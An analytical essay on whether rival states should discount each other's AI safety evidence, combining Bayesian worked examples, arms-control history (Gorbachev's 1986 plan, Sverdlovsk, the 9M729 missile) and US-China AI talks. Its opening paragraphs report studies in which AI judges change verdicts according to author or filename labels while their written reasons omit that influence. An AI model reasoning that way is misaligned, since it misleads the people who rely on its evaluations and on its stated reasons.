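Company names can have a similar effect. Saraf, Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge each other's writing under true and false names. In one set of comparisons, preference for Claude's texts fell from 60% when they were labeled Claude to 18% when they were labeled Gemini.

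More recent models show smaller average effects, but the effects are hard to predict. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score four documents he had written, changing only the filename, which named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, "Sergey", "Chen" or nobody. Across 10,944 scores on a scale from 0 to 10, the typical label moved the average by 0.1 to 0.2 points, and no model consistently preferred its own name. Compared with files that named nobody, Gemini scored files with a competitor's name about 0.18 points lower on average, while Claude scored them about 0.28 points higher.

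Individual documents showed larger differences than these averages. Claude scored one document 0.75 points higher under its own name than under a rival's, and another 0.56 points lower. Popov found the same instability when he repeated the test with 90 AI-written texts. A verifier could correct for a model that always took half a point off a rival's reports, but no fixed correction works when the error changes direction from one document to the next.

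Reading the model's explanations would do little to reveal the influence of source labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that these labels changed models' verdicts, but the models' written reasons almost never mentioned them. Models can also trust a source too much. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 11 of 13 models favored information from governments and newspapers over conflicting information from private individuals. Such a model might accept a host government's official report over an engineer's statement that the report is false.

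Software has one advantage over a human analyst, who cannot forget who sent a report. An agency can run the same model on the report twice, with and without the author's name. Advice from the University of Zurich, published by the German science news service idw, is to treat any change in the result when the source is added as a warning sign, score against fixed criteria, and keep a human reviewer. Popov suggests scrambling identifying labels before the analysis and averaging over several models. He adds that style is harder to remove than a filename, and the amount of electricity recorded in a log from Aldia's largest data center would be enough to identify its owner.

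## When is it reasonable to discount a rival's evidence?

How much to discount a rival's report depends on how often the rival would send the same report if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the size of the warranted discount, measured as a loss of belief in the report. Any larger discount is excessive.

### A worked example

Suppose Aldia runs an agreed safety test on its newest model and sends Borea the result. Safe models pass the test 90% of the time, and unsafe models pass 20% of the time. Before seeing the result, a Borean reader thinks the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe.

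If she is certain that Aldia reports honestly, a reported pass is 4.5 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies her starting odds by this likelihood ratio, so even odds become 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance that the system is safe.

Now let m be the probability that Aldia reports a pass whatever the test showed. The likelihood ratio of a reported pass becomes:

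(m + 0.9(1 − m)) / (m + 0.2(1 − m))

| m | Likelihood ratio of a reported pass | Belief that the system is safe after a pass | Belief after a reported failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 82% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 3.25 | 76% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 61% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 52% | 11% |

At m = 0.5, the warranted discount is about 21 percentage points, from 82% to 61%. The report still deserves some belief because Aldia passes on the real result half the time.

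The last column does not change because a source that sometimes reports a pass regardless of the result never invents a failure. An unsafe system leads to a reported failure with probability 0.8(1 − m) and a safe one with probability 0.1(1 − m). The (1 − m) cancels, leaving a ratio of 8 in favor of danger at every m below 1. An admission against interest, such as a developer disclosing its own failed safety test, should therefore keep its full weight even with an official who thinks the developer lies about everything, since a lying developer would have reported a pass.

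An admission of failure is strong evidence only if it hurts the source. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, points out that a laboratory that warns of a dangerous capability also reveals that it can build a system with that capability. When Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". If a source would report a failure one time in five regardless of the test result, the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 3, and belief in safety falls to 25% instead of 11%. Unflattering admissions, such as that a safety filter leaked or that staff skipped a test, probably deserve more weight than admissions of alarming power.

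### Can a clean report be bad news?

A rival's clean report is a sign of danger only if the rival is more likely to report a pass when its system is unsafe than when it is safe. Suppose Aldia is always honest about safe systems but sometimes fakes a pass for systems it knows to be unsafe. It would have to do so more than 87.5% of the time before a pass counted against safety. Even if it always did so, a reader's belief that the system is safe would fall only from 50% to 47%, because safe systems also pass nine times in ten. For that belief to fall further, Aldia would have to conceal passes by safe systems, which it would seldom have reason to do.

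People seem to reverse their beliefs much more readily than this. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compared two Bayesian accounts of unreliable sources. In one, an unreliable source speaks at random, so listeners should ignore it. In the other, a source can be "anti-reliable", like a used-car dealer whose praise for one of two cars suggests that the other is better.

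Collins and colleagues asked 99 people to rate claims from 0 to 10, before and after learning who had made them. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and the speaker was either a specialist nurse or a drug addict. Reliable speakers raised belief by about 1.8 points, and unreliable ones lowered it by 0.7. In a repeat with 79 people, belief rose by 2.2 and fell by 1.7. But a drug addict would presumably praise valium whether or not it helped a cough, so his praise should have left belief roughly unchanged. Collins and colleagues warn that if political opponents treat each other's evidence as proof of the opposite, their views may polarize quickly.

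### Three readers of one report

Three Borean officials, all starting from even odds, read that Aldia's model has passed.

An engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that Aldia would report a pass regardless of the result. After reading Aldia's report, she is 60% confident that the model is safe. An intelligence analyst who once caught Aldia faking inspection records puts the chance at 90%, and his confidence rises to 52%. A minister puts the chance at 50%, and his confidence falls to 40%.

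The engineer believes the report more than the others do, but her excess discount is 16 points, because she should have reached 76% given her own estimate of Aldia's honesty. The analyst hardly changes his estimate but has no excess discount, provided Aldia's record supports his 90%. The minister should have risen to 61%, so his excess discount is 21 points. He instead lowered his estimate after the pass, which nothing he believes about Aldia would justify.

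People's conclusions are a poor guide to bias if they started with different beliefs. An official who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model was safe would reach only 45% even if she trusted Aldia as much as the engineer does.

Readers also learn about a source from what it reports. Participants in the first study by Collins and colleagues trusted a speaker less after an unexpected claim, though a repeat of the study was inconclusive. Losing trust in this way can be reasonable. Suppose two officials each think there is a 50% chance that Aldia is always honest and a 50% chance that it always reports a pass. One is 90% sure that the model is safe, and the other is 90% sure that it is dangerous. After a reported pass, the first should raise their estimate that Aldia always reports a pass to 55%, and the second should raise theirs to 79%. Henderson and Gebharter similarly show,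 in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, that people with different initial views of a source can grow further apart in their beliefs after seeing the same evidence, without reading it in a biased way.

If Aldia reported even one failure, both officials would know that it does not always report a pass. They could then give its next pass full weight, raising even odds to 82% instead of 61%. An honest host therefore benefits from disclosing failures early, before much depends on them. But a dishonest host can also admit a small failure so that people will believe a later lie.

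### When does it pay to mislead?

A host chooses whether to mislead, so a reader estimating m has to consider what the host would gain by doing so. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain when to believe such statements, using the example of Sally, who is applying to a company with one demanding job and one easy job. If Sally would be happiest in the job that fits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the company can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, the company learns nothing from her claim to be able.

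In a middle case, Sally wants to seem slightly more capable than she is. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker in this position can still convey a broad range, so the company might believe "above average" but not an exact score. The ranges widen as the speaker's interests move away from the listener's. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, talk conveys nothing useful, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024). The slides credit the economist Thomas Schelling with noticing this contrast between common and opposed interests in 1960.

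A rival would often like others to believe its own model is safe, whether or not it is. It has more reason to be candid about a flaw in software that both countries use, because its own systems are exposed too. Its statements about its model may therefore deserve a larger discount than its statements about shared software.

Ignoring everything a rival says can be self-fulfilling. Farrell and Rabin note that if the listener disregards everything, the speaker has no reason to be accurate, and the listener is then right to disregard her. If Borea throws away every report from Aldia, Aldia's staff will soon stop taking care over them, and a discount that was excessive at first will become warranted.

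### Withholding without lying

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk and verifiable disclosure at opposite ends of a range. In verifiable disclosure, a party can withhold information but cannot lie. Much of AI verification is an attempt to move a host's reports from cheap talk toward verifiable disclosure by making results harder to forge.

A host that cannot forge results can still choose which ones to send. Suppose Aldia runs the test five times and sends one genuine pass. If the attempts are independent, an unsafe system passes at least once 67% of the time, and a safe one practically always does. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, so a reader who knows what Aldia did should be about 60% confident that the system is safe. Her confidence should be almost the same if Aldia ran the test once but half the time reported a pass whatever the result. With ten attempts, it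 should be 53%. A verifier therefore needs to know how many tests the host ran as well as whether the score is authentic.

Silence can also be informative. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modeled buyers who assume that anything a salesman withholds is unfavorable to his product. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* explains how this could lead every firm to disclose. The firm with the best results publishes them, so the audience infers that silent firms have worse results. The second-best firm then publishes to avoid being mistaken for a weaker one, and the same reasoning applies to each firm after it.

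*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which senders disclosed favorable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. The participants were not rivals, but governments may likewise worry too little about the reports a rival doesn't send, while discounting too heavily the ones it does.

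However, a rival may stay silent for reasons other than guilt. In Ding's model, a laboratory that warns others about a dangerous capability it has found helps them protect themselves, but may also prompt a competitor to speed up its research. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose most from such a speed-up, so they keep quiet more often. A silent laboratory may also have found nothing, or may not want to pay for the checks that would make its warning credible. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, silence can also be the safest choice for a firm that is unsure what its audience wants.

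One remedy is to make silence easier to interpret. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on outside evaluators working inside AI companies, describes a contract clause that would let a developer block publication of the evaluators' findings but require it to disclose the review's purpose and dates. Readers would at least know that a review had taken place and could ask why the findings were not published.

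### Costly signals

A host can also take a step that would harm it more if it were cheating. In the economist Michael Spence's classic example, an able worker may get more education than a less able one would find worth matching. An AI developer might similarly agree to unannounced inspections, which would take some time and privacy from a compliant developer but could expose one that had broken the rules. If 80% of compliant hosts would agree and only 20% of cheating ones would, agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4. That is nearly as strong as a pass reported by a perfectly honest source, even though the host has reported nothing. The signal is weaker between military rivals because a compliant state may refuse in order to protect unrelated secrets.

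### Is authorship a fair clue?

Ross points out that who makes a proposal can be a fair clue to its value, but it is a weaker clue where the rivals' interests overlap. Two states that both fear an accident with a powerful AI system can both gain from the same limit on training runs, so the limit is not necessarily bad for one just because the other wants it.

A Borean official would make a similar mistake with evidence by arguing that Aldia's report must be false because Aldia gains if Borea believes it. Aldia would gain from that belief even if the report were true. Its motive is a good reason to raise m, which weakens the report, but the report is evidence of danger only if Aldia would be more likely to send it about an unsafe system than a safe one.

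### How could anyone prove it?

Excess discount is hard to prove because a reader's estimate of m may already include it. The analyst may have chosen 90% because of Aldia's record, or only because Aldia is a rival. Treaty partners have badly deceived some states, so a high figure is sometimes right. Outsiders usually can't check the figure, because the record is short and much of the relevant intelligence is secret.

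People also trust a source more when its message suits them. Thaler (2020) showed this in *The Fake News Effect* by asking about 1,000 Americans questions on subjects such as crime and climate change. Participants first gave an answer they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower, without knowing whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Since they thought both directions equally likely, neither message was evidence about the source. Yet they rated messages that suited their political party 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics, and a replication a year later confirmed the main findings. A Borean official could do the same by deciding that Aldia is honest when it reports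 failures and dishonest when it reports passes. Some of that difference in trust is warranted under the model, so the official might never notice the unwarranted part.

Researchers can separate the warranted part of a discount from the excess by showing the author's name on a report to only one of two similar groups of specialists and asking both groups to estimate m. Suppose the group that does not see a name assumes m = 0.1 and reaches 76%, while the group that sees Aldia's name assumes m = 0.5 and reaches 55%. The second group's estimate of m would justify 61%, so 15 points of the 21-point gap follow from that estimate and 6 are excess. *Bayesian or biased?* used a similar benchmark for political questions, measuring people's beliefs before and after they received imperfect information and comparing the result with what an unbiased Bayesian would believe.

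Even then, the 15 points are warranted only if m = 0.5 is a fair estimate for Aldia. Researchers could avoid that question by using evidence that Aldia had no chance to alter. Borean engineers could test a model on their own machines and tell one group of analysts that it came from Aldia and another that it came from a Borean company. Both groups would state their beliefs before and after seeing the score. If the score raised confidence less in the group that heard Aldia's name, the difference would be excess discount, because Aldia could not have faked the score. An analyst could still object that Aldia might have trained the model to recognize the test, and the researchers would have to ask whether she had the same worry about the Borean company.

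## How have military rivals received each other's proposals and data?

Governments cannot run the controlled comparisons that would separate justified from excessive distrust of a rival's proposals and data. But where archives have opened or the facts have come out, historians can compare what a government believed about a rival's offer with what was true. This test is cruder, because a sensible official will sometimes doubt a true report. The reasons officials gave at the time also matter.

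### Gorbachev's plan to abolish nuclear weapons

In a letter dated January 14, 1986, Gorbachev sent President Reagan the plan that Stillinger and Ross later described to people on the sidewalk. He announced it publicly the next day without waiting for an answer. Its first stage would halve long-range nuclear weapons and remove American and Soviet medium-range missiles from Europe. Britain, France and China would join from 1990, and the last nuclear weapons would be gone by 2000. The plan also banned weapons in space, which would have stopped the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defense program.

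Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2016) show that Reagan's advisers disagreed about how to respond to Gorbachev's plan. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "essentially warmed-over Soviet ideas" and advised Reagan to offer nothing until the Soviets answered earlier American proposals. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the arms control agency, thought Gorbachev was exploiting Reagan's hope for a nuclear-free world to stop SDI. Secretary of State George Shultz wanted to answer with an American plan.

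Reagan liked the goal of Gorbachev's January 1986 plan, which was to eliminate nuclear weapons by 2000, and reportedly asked why the world should wait that long. He wrote in his diary that some advisers wanted to call the plan a publicity stunt and that he had refused, because if it was one, the Soviets would reveal that themselves. Five weeks after the proposal, he replied that the plan was "significant and positive", but his only new offer concerned medium-range missiles.

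The critics had reasons beyond the fact that the proposal came from Gorbachev. American officials noted that the Soviet bloc had larger conventional forces in Europe, and British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told Reagan that a world without nuclear weapons would favor the East.

Later accounts by Soviet officials partly support the critics. The officers and diplomats who drafted the plan thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, which would give Moscow a propaganda advantage. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, reasoned that if the Americans accepted, the Soviet Union could exploit its advantage in conventional weapons. But Gorbachev thought Reagan might agree, and he used the plan to commit his own military to deep cuts. Within two years he had accepted the American position on medium-range missiles and strict verification.

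Weinberger and Adelman were therefore right to suspect propaganda but wrong about Gorbachev. Their doubt was mostly warranted, though it would have become excessive if Reagan had followed Weinberger's advice to offer nothing new, because a counteroffer was an easy way to find out whether Gorbachev was serious.

It is harder to say how much Gorbachev's name mattered, because some critics disliked nuclear abolition whoever proposed it. Shultz recalled that Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, had called Reagan's own wish for a nuclear-free world a delusion. But in its guidance on discussing the plan in public, the administration told officials to treat Soviet ideas as responses to American ones and to avoid calling them Gorbachev's proposals.

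Gorbachev also discounted what Reagan offered. At their summit in Reykjavik that October, Reagan repeatedly promised to share SDI technology. Gorbachev didn't believe him, and remarked that the United States would not even share automated dairy equipment. Minutes of White House meetings show that Reagan meant the offer, though several of his officials probably did not. Gorbachev seems to have misjudged Reagan but been about right to doubt that the government would follow through.

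### The zero option

In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the medium-range missiles that the United States planned to station in Western Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own. According to Boston Review, the Soviets would have given up 1,100 missiles in return for a promise not to deploy American ones that did not yet exist. Thomas Graham, then a senior arms control official, said the administration chose these terms so that the talks would fail and the deployment would go ahead. Others denied this, but Perle, who devised the offer, recalled that Weinberger had resisted it because he "was afraid the Soviets would accept it".

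Moscow refused Reagan's zero option for intermediate-range missiles. In 1983 Reagan set it aside and proposed equal numbers of missiles instead, which also failed. Then in February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that any deal on these missiles also limit the Strategic Defense Initiative, and a treaty close to the original offer became possible.

Some Western politicians who had put up with the zero option for years now attacked it. A conservative group took out advertisements calling the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty appeasement. Robert Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, said he did not trust Gorbachev. Reagan signed the treaty anyway in December 1987. Thatcher later wrote that she had always disliked the zero option and had gone along with it hoping the Soviets would never accept it.

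Thatcher's opinion of the terms had not changed, although the offer seemed to lose its appeal once it became available. She had hidden her opinion while Soviet refusal kept the terms from taking effect. Dole doubted Gorbachev's reliability, which is general distrust rather than a reaction to the offer becoming available.

West Germany provides better evidence of devaluation. In February 1986 its chancellor, Helmut Kohl, supported removing all medium-range missiles from Europe, but by 1987 his government was among the treaty's most hostile critics. Here too the terms had changed, because the treaty also covered shorter-range missiles. The record doesn't show that anyone valued the zero option less simply because Moscow had accepted it.

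The Soviet refusal of 1981 is easier to judge, because the United States was asking Moscow to give up existing missiles in exchange for canceling planned ones, and some American officials hoped it would refuse. Gorbachev's biographer Andrei Grachev compares this with the Soviet proposal of 1986, whose drafters also expected a refusal. Each government had good reason to suspect that the other's offers were for show. But such an offer can still bind the government that made it. Shultz recalled that after standing by the zero option for so long, the United States could not have backed out without a political disaster.

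### Counting soldiers in Vienna

In October 1973, diplomats from NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began negotiating troop cuts in central Europe. They were still meeting weekly seven years later, according to Brady's *Negotiating European Security* (1981). They could not agree on how many soldiers the Pact had.

NATO wanted both sides to end up with equal forces, so the size of each side's cut depended on the starting count. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms*, Western data implied that the Pact would have to withdraw about 240,000 troops and NATO 90,000 to 100,000. If NATO had accepted the Eastern claim that the forces were already about equal, the Pact would have had to withdraw roughly 140,000 fewer troops. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe*, Soviet negotiators also objected to the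 word "balanced" in the name of the talks.

NATO had good reason to doubt a figure that so benefited the side supplying it. But its own estimates of the same armies were uncertain too, and its members could not agree on a number. A document released by the CIA instructs the American delegation at an alliance conference to record a reservation if its allies voted for Pact totals "materially higher" than those agreed in June.

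In December 1985 NATO accepted the East's own framework for a limited first agreement, with small American and Soviet cuts followed by a freeze. It also stopped demanding that the two sides settle the troop numbers beforehand. In a July 1986 statement (Reagan Library, 1986), Reagan complained that the Pact had not responded constructively. If his account is fair, the East lost interest in its own framework once the West took it up, much as some Western politicians did with the zero option. His account also suggests that the dispute over numbers was not the only obstacle. The talks ended in 1989 without a treaty.

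By then the Warsaw Pact had published detailed figures that showed "rough parity" between the alliances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. NATO's supreme commander, General John Galvin, disagreed, but noted that NATO had sought such data for many years and said negotiators could now start with a better understanding of each side's perspective, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*.

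The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* gives counts from the IISS, an independent London institute. They put NATO slightly ahead in troops, with 2.34 million to the Pact's 2.14 million, but far behind in main battle tanks, with 22,200 to 53,000. These totals covered a much larger area than the Vienna talks, so they cannot settle the earlier dispute. The two alliances never agreed on a count for central Europe. NATO's suspicion of the Pact's figures was warranted, but there is no way to tell whether it discounted them by the right amount.

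### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city that foreigners could not freely visit. Anthrax mainly affects livestock, but several countries had also developed it as a weapon, which a 1972 treaty banned. When the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet government replied that people had eaten illegally sold meat from sick animals.

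Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, use declassified files to trace the American response. Analysts found satellite images from the previous spring that showed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city. They concluded that an accident there had released anthrax spores into the air and dismissed the claim that contaminated meat was the cause.

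Some influential American scientists believed the Soviet explanation of the anthrax outbreak, according to Frontline's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk*. The best known was the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a longtime opponent of biological weapons whom the CIA had asked to review its evidence. He met Soviet doctors in Moscow in 1986 and helped bring three of them to the United States in 1988.

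The Soviet doctors said that 96 people had fallen ill in the Sverdlovsk outbreak, 79 of them with intestinal anthrax, and showed photographs from autopsies. They traced the outbreak to a 29-ton batch of animal feed from a plant that had kept no record of sterilization times. Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called this account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. Anthrax was common in the region's livestock, and tainted sausage had killed 27 people in another Soviet city in 1927. He wanted a thorough review of the American version and also asked the Soviets to open the military site.

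In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, said that the military had caused it. The admission was only partly against his interest, because he was blaming a government he had replaced. Meselson himself gathered stronger evidence when he took a team to the city that June and again in 1993.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) maps where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers worked from a list of the dead, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with families. The map places 60 of the patients in a strip about four kilometers long that began at Compound 19. Farther along the same line, livestock had died in six villages, the most distant 50 kilometers away.

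Meselson and his colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19 on Monday, April 2. They got the date from military reservists who lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes inside the strip, starting that day. The wind blew along the strip for most of the day and seldom did so during the rest of the month. One co-author, Olga Yampolskaya, was a doctor who had treated the victims and attended the Moscow meetings in 1986.

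Later work agrees with them. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, recovered the strain's DNA from two victims and found no sign of genetic engineering. They describe the site as a production plant. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the leak to a clogged filter that workers removed and did not replace. The amount released is still disputed, with estimates ranging from a few milligrams to several kilograms.

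American intelligence had good grounds for rejecting the Soviet account, but it was wrong about some details. Analysts thought the later deaths must have come from contaminated meat, but a single release of spores can explain them because spores may stay in the lungs for weeks before causing illness.

Meselson was a careful scientist, but he was wrong to trust the Soviet account. The Soviet file was detailed and agreed with the medical literature, but everything in it came through officials of the state under suspicion. A government hiding a weapons plant would also have tried to make its story consistent, so consistency was weak evidence. Meselson also had a reason to distrust the accuser. American officials had charged the Soviet Union and its allies with using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and research that he took part in had undermined the charge. His doubts about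 the American officials were reasonable, but they were not evidence that the Soviet account was true.

### A missile on display

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty, and it later identified the missile in question as the 9M729. Coats, who then directed American intelligence, presented its case in *Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty Violation*. He said Russia had tested the missile well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher and over shorter distances from a mobile one. In December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers declared for the first time that the missile violated the treaty, and the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. INF Treaty Termination Strategy Falls Short* (2018).

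On January 23, 2019, Russia showed the missile's launch container and launcher to journalists and foreign officers near Moscow. It said the missile had a range of 480 kilometers, 10 kilometers less than an older, permitted missile. RFE/RL reported that officials from the United States, Britain, France, Germany, NATO and the European Union had turned down invitations.

Space Daily's *US slams Russia over missile treaty* reports that American officials rejected the idea of a display before it took place. Andrea Thompson, the chief American negotiator, compared it to judging how far a car can go by looking at it. Defense Daily reported that she also dismissed the idea of watching a test launch, because Russia would choose the missile and the fuel. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said that looking at one missile would not be enough.

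This argument is sound regardless of Russia's record. A missile container would look the same whether the missile could fly 480 kilometers or 2,000, so the display had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and deserved almost no weight from anyone.

The Russian officers' statements were more useful than their display. *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), by an independent analyst, points out that the head of Russia's missile forces made a claim that could be proved false. He said that, apart from intercontinental missiles, no surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014 had flown beyond the treaty limit. The analyst wanted the United States to deny this explicitly if its evidence was strong, but expected it to repeat its talking points.

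An aide to a Chinese military attaché, one of 21 foreign officers who attended Russia's event, told AFP that he had seen no concrete evidence from the American side. China was not neutral, since it benefited from a treaty that bound the United States but not itself. Still, because the Americans skipped the event, the officers there heard only Russia's side.

The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019. Six years later, Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia was firing the 9M729 missile at his country. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites a Ukrainian official's count of 23 launches since August 2025, including one of over 1,200 kilometers. The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025) reports that analysts reviewed images of debris marked 9M729.

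A flight of 1,200 kilometers is very hard to reconcile with a stated range of 480, so discounting the stated range was warranted. Still, Ukraine is at war with Russia and gains from reporting such flights, and Russia could have improved the missile since 2019.

### Bias or strategy?

Every government that disbelieved its rival in these cases also stood to gain from doing so. It might have refused whatever it believed.

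| Case | Verdict | What the doubters stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbachev's plan | Doubt warranted, but offering nothing in reply would have been excessive | Keeping SDI, and nuclear protection for Western Europe |
| Zero option | No proof of excess discount | Keeping American missiles in Europe |
| Vienna troop figures | No verdict possible | Larger cuts for the Pact than for NATO |
| Sverdlovsk | Warranted discount in Washington, misplaced trust among some scientists | A stronger case that Moscow broke treaties |
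| 9M729 | Warranted discount | Freedom from a treaty that did not bind China |

*Negotiating Primacy*, a history of the talks on long-range weapons in the 1980s, favors the strategic explanation. By 1980 the Soviet Union had about 75% of its long-range warheads on land-based missiles, while the United States had 24% on land-based missiles and half on submarines. American negotiators said that large land-based missiles threatened stability and that their own new weapons contributed to it. Soviet negotiators wanted limits on missile defense and on the advanced weapons in which the Americans led. Each side proposed cuts that would hurt the other more and presented them as good for both, so a recipient who assumed that a proposal favored the side making it was usually correct.

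But strategy does not explain everything. Weinberger and Adelman also called Gorbachev's plan propaganda in secret memos to the president. If they had thought it was a good offer and attacked it only for effect, the memos would probably show it. The memos may not be entirely candid, though, since both men were trying to win an argument about SDI.

The quarrel among NATO members over Warsaw Pact troop numbers is better evidence that the West's doubts about the Pact's data were sincere. Higher estimates would have strengthened the Western demand for unequal cuts, yet the American delegation had orders to object if its allies raised the totals. Those orders make little sense if the data dispute was only a pretext.

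The difference matters because better evidence cannot overcome a refusal made for strategic reasons. No inspection would have persuaded Weinberger to give up SDI, but a few weeks of access to Sverdlovsk in 1980 might have settled the dispute about anthrax.

None of the five cases clearly shows a government discounting its rival's proposals or data more than was justified, though these governments had good reasons for doubt, which could have made bias hard to detect.

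### Why the disbelief lasted

The Vienna negotiators argued about troop numbers before they had agreed on whom to count, so their totals could differ even if neither side lied. The talks left out Hungary at Soviet insistence. NATO informally included three French divisions in West Germany, although France had refused to take part. The same problem affected the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which both alliances signed. Moscow moved tanks and other weapons into units such as coastal defense and then claimed that the treaty's limits did not apply to those weapons. The United States responded by holding up ratification in February 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Over my dead body!*

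The Sverdlovsk dispute lasted thirteen years because foreign investigators could not enter the city. The Soviet government instead sent doctors abroad with photographs. Once investigators could enter, they found the source in two visits, even though the KGB had removed the hospital files. The INF Treaty gave each side the right to inspect the other's missile sites, but that right lapsed in 2001, so in 2019 Russia could decide what visitors would see.

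No neutral party measured anything in these disputes. The Pact supplied its own figures, and NATO got its figures for the Pact from its members' intelligence services. Thompson's objection to a test launch implies that measuring the missile's range would have worked if Russia had not controlled the conditions. The superpowers did something similar when they eased their dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests by measuring explosions together. Some later treaties relied on joint inspections and shared surveillance flights.

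Records were unusually persuasive when nobody had made them to support a side in the dispute. The wind readings that pointed to Compound 19 came from the city's own airport, and an American research center in Colorado had kept a copy. In 1991 negotiators also settled a discrepancy of 20,000 to 40,000 in the Soviet weapons data, partly by using a letter that the Soviet foreign minister had sent in October 1990, before the treaty was signed. The letter supported the Soviet position, and the Soviet government had been telling the truth about this number even though it was bending the rules on coastal defense.

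American secrecy also prolonged the disbelief. Meselson complained in 1988 that the American evidence on Sverdlovsk remained largely classified, and in 2019 the United States would not publish the tracking data behind its case against the 9M729. The United States was right about the main point both times, but outsiders had to take its word against Moscow's, and its claims about yellow rain had proved unreliable. A state that catches a rival cheating through secret intelligence may be unable to convince others without revealing how it knows.

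## Do the United States and China discount each other's AI safety evidence?

The archives on American and Chinese talks about AI are still closed, so the evidence comes from officials' public statements and each side's reactions to particular findings. In that evidence, the two sides attack each other's motives much more often than each other's measurements, so it is hard to tell whether they disbelieve a result or only dislike who benefits from it.

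### What the two governments have agreed

When President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety but gave few details (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterward that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. By the next day, Beijing had not said whether it accepted (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two sides had kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion.

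China accepted the proposal five days after Bessent's announcement, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. Reactive devaluation would predict a slower and colder response to a rival's idea, but the proposal asked very little of China. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what the recipient of an alert should do, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

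The two governments announced the talks in nearly identical words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. They differed mainly in what they called the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese statement still called it AI.

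Their accounts diverged further in November, when the leaders met again in Shenzhen. The table takes the US account from Bessent's remarks, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and the Chinese account from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

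| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
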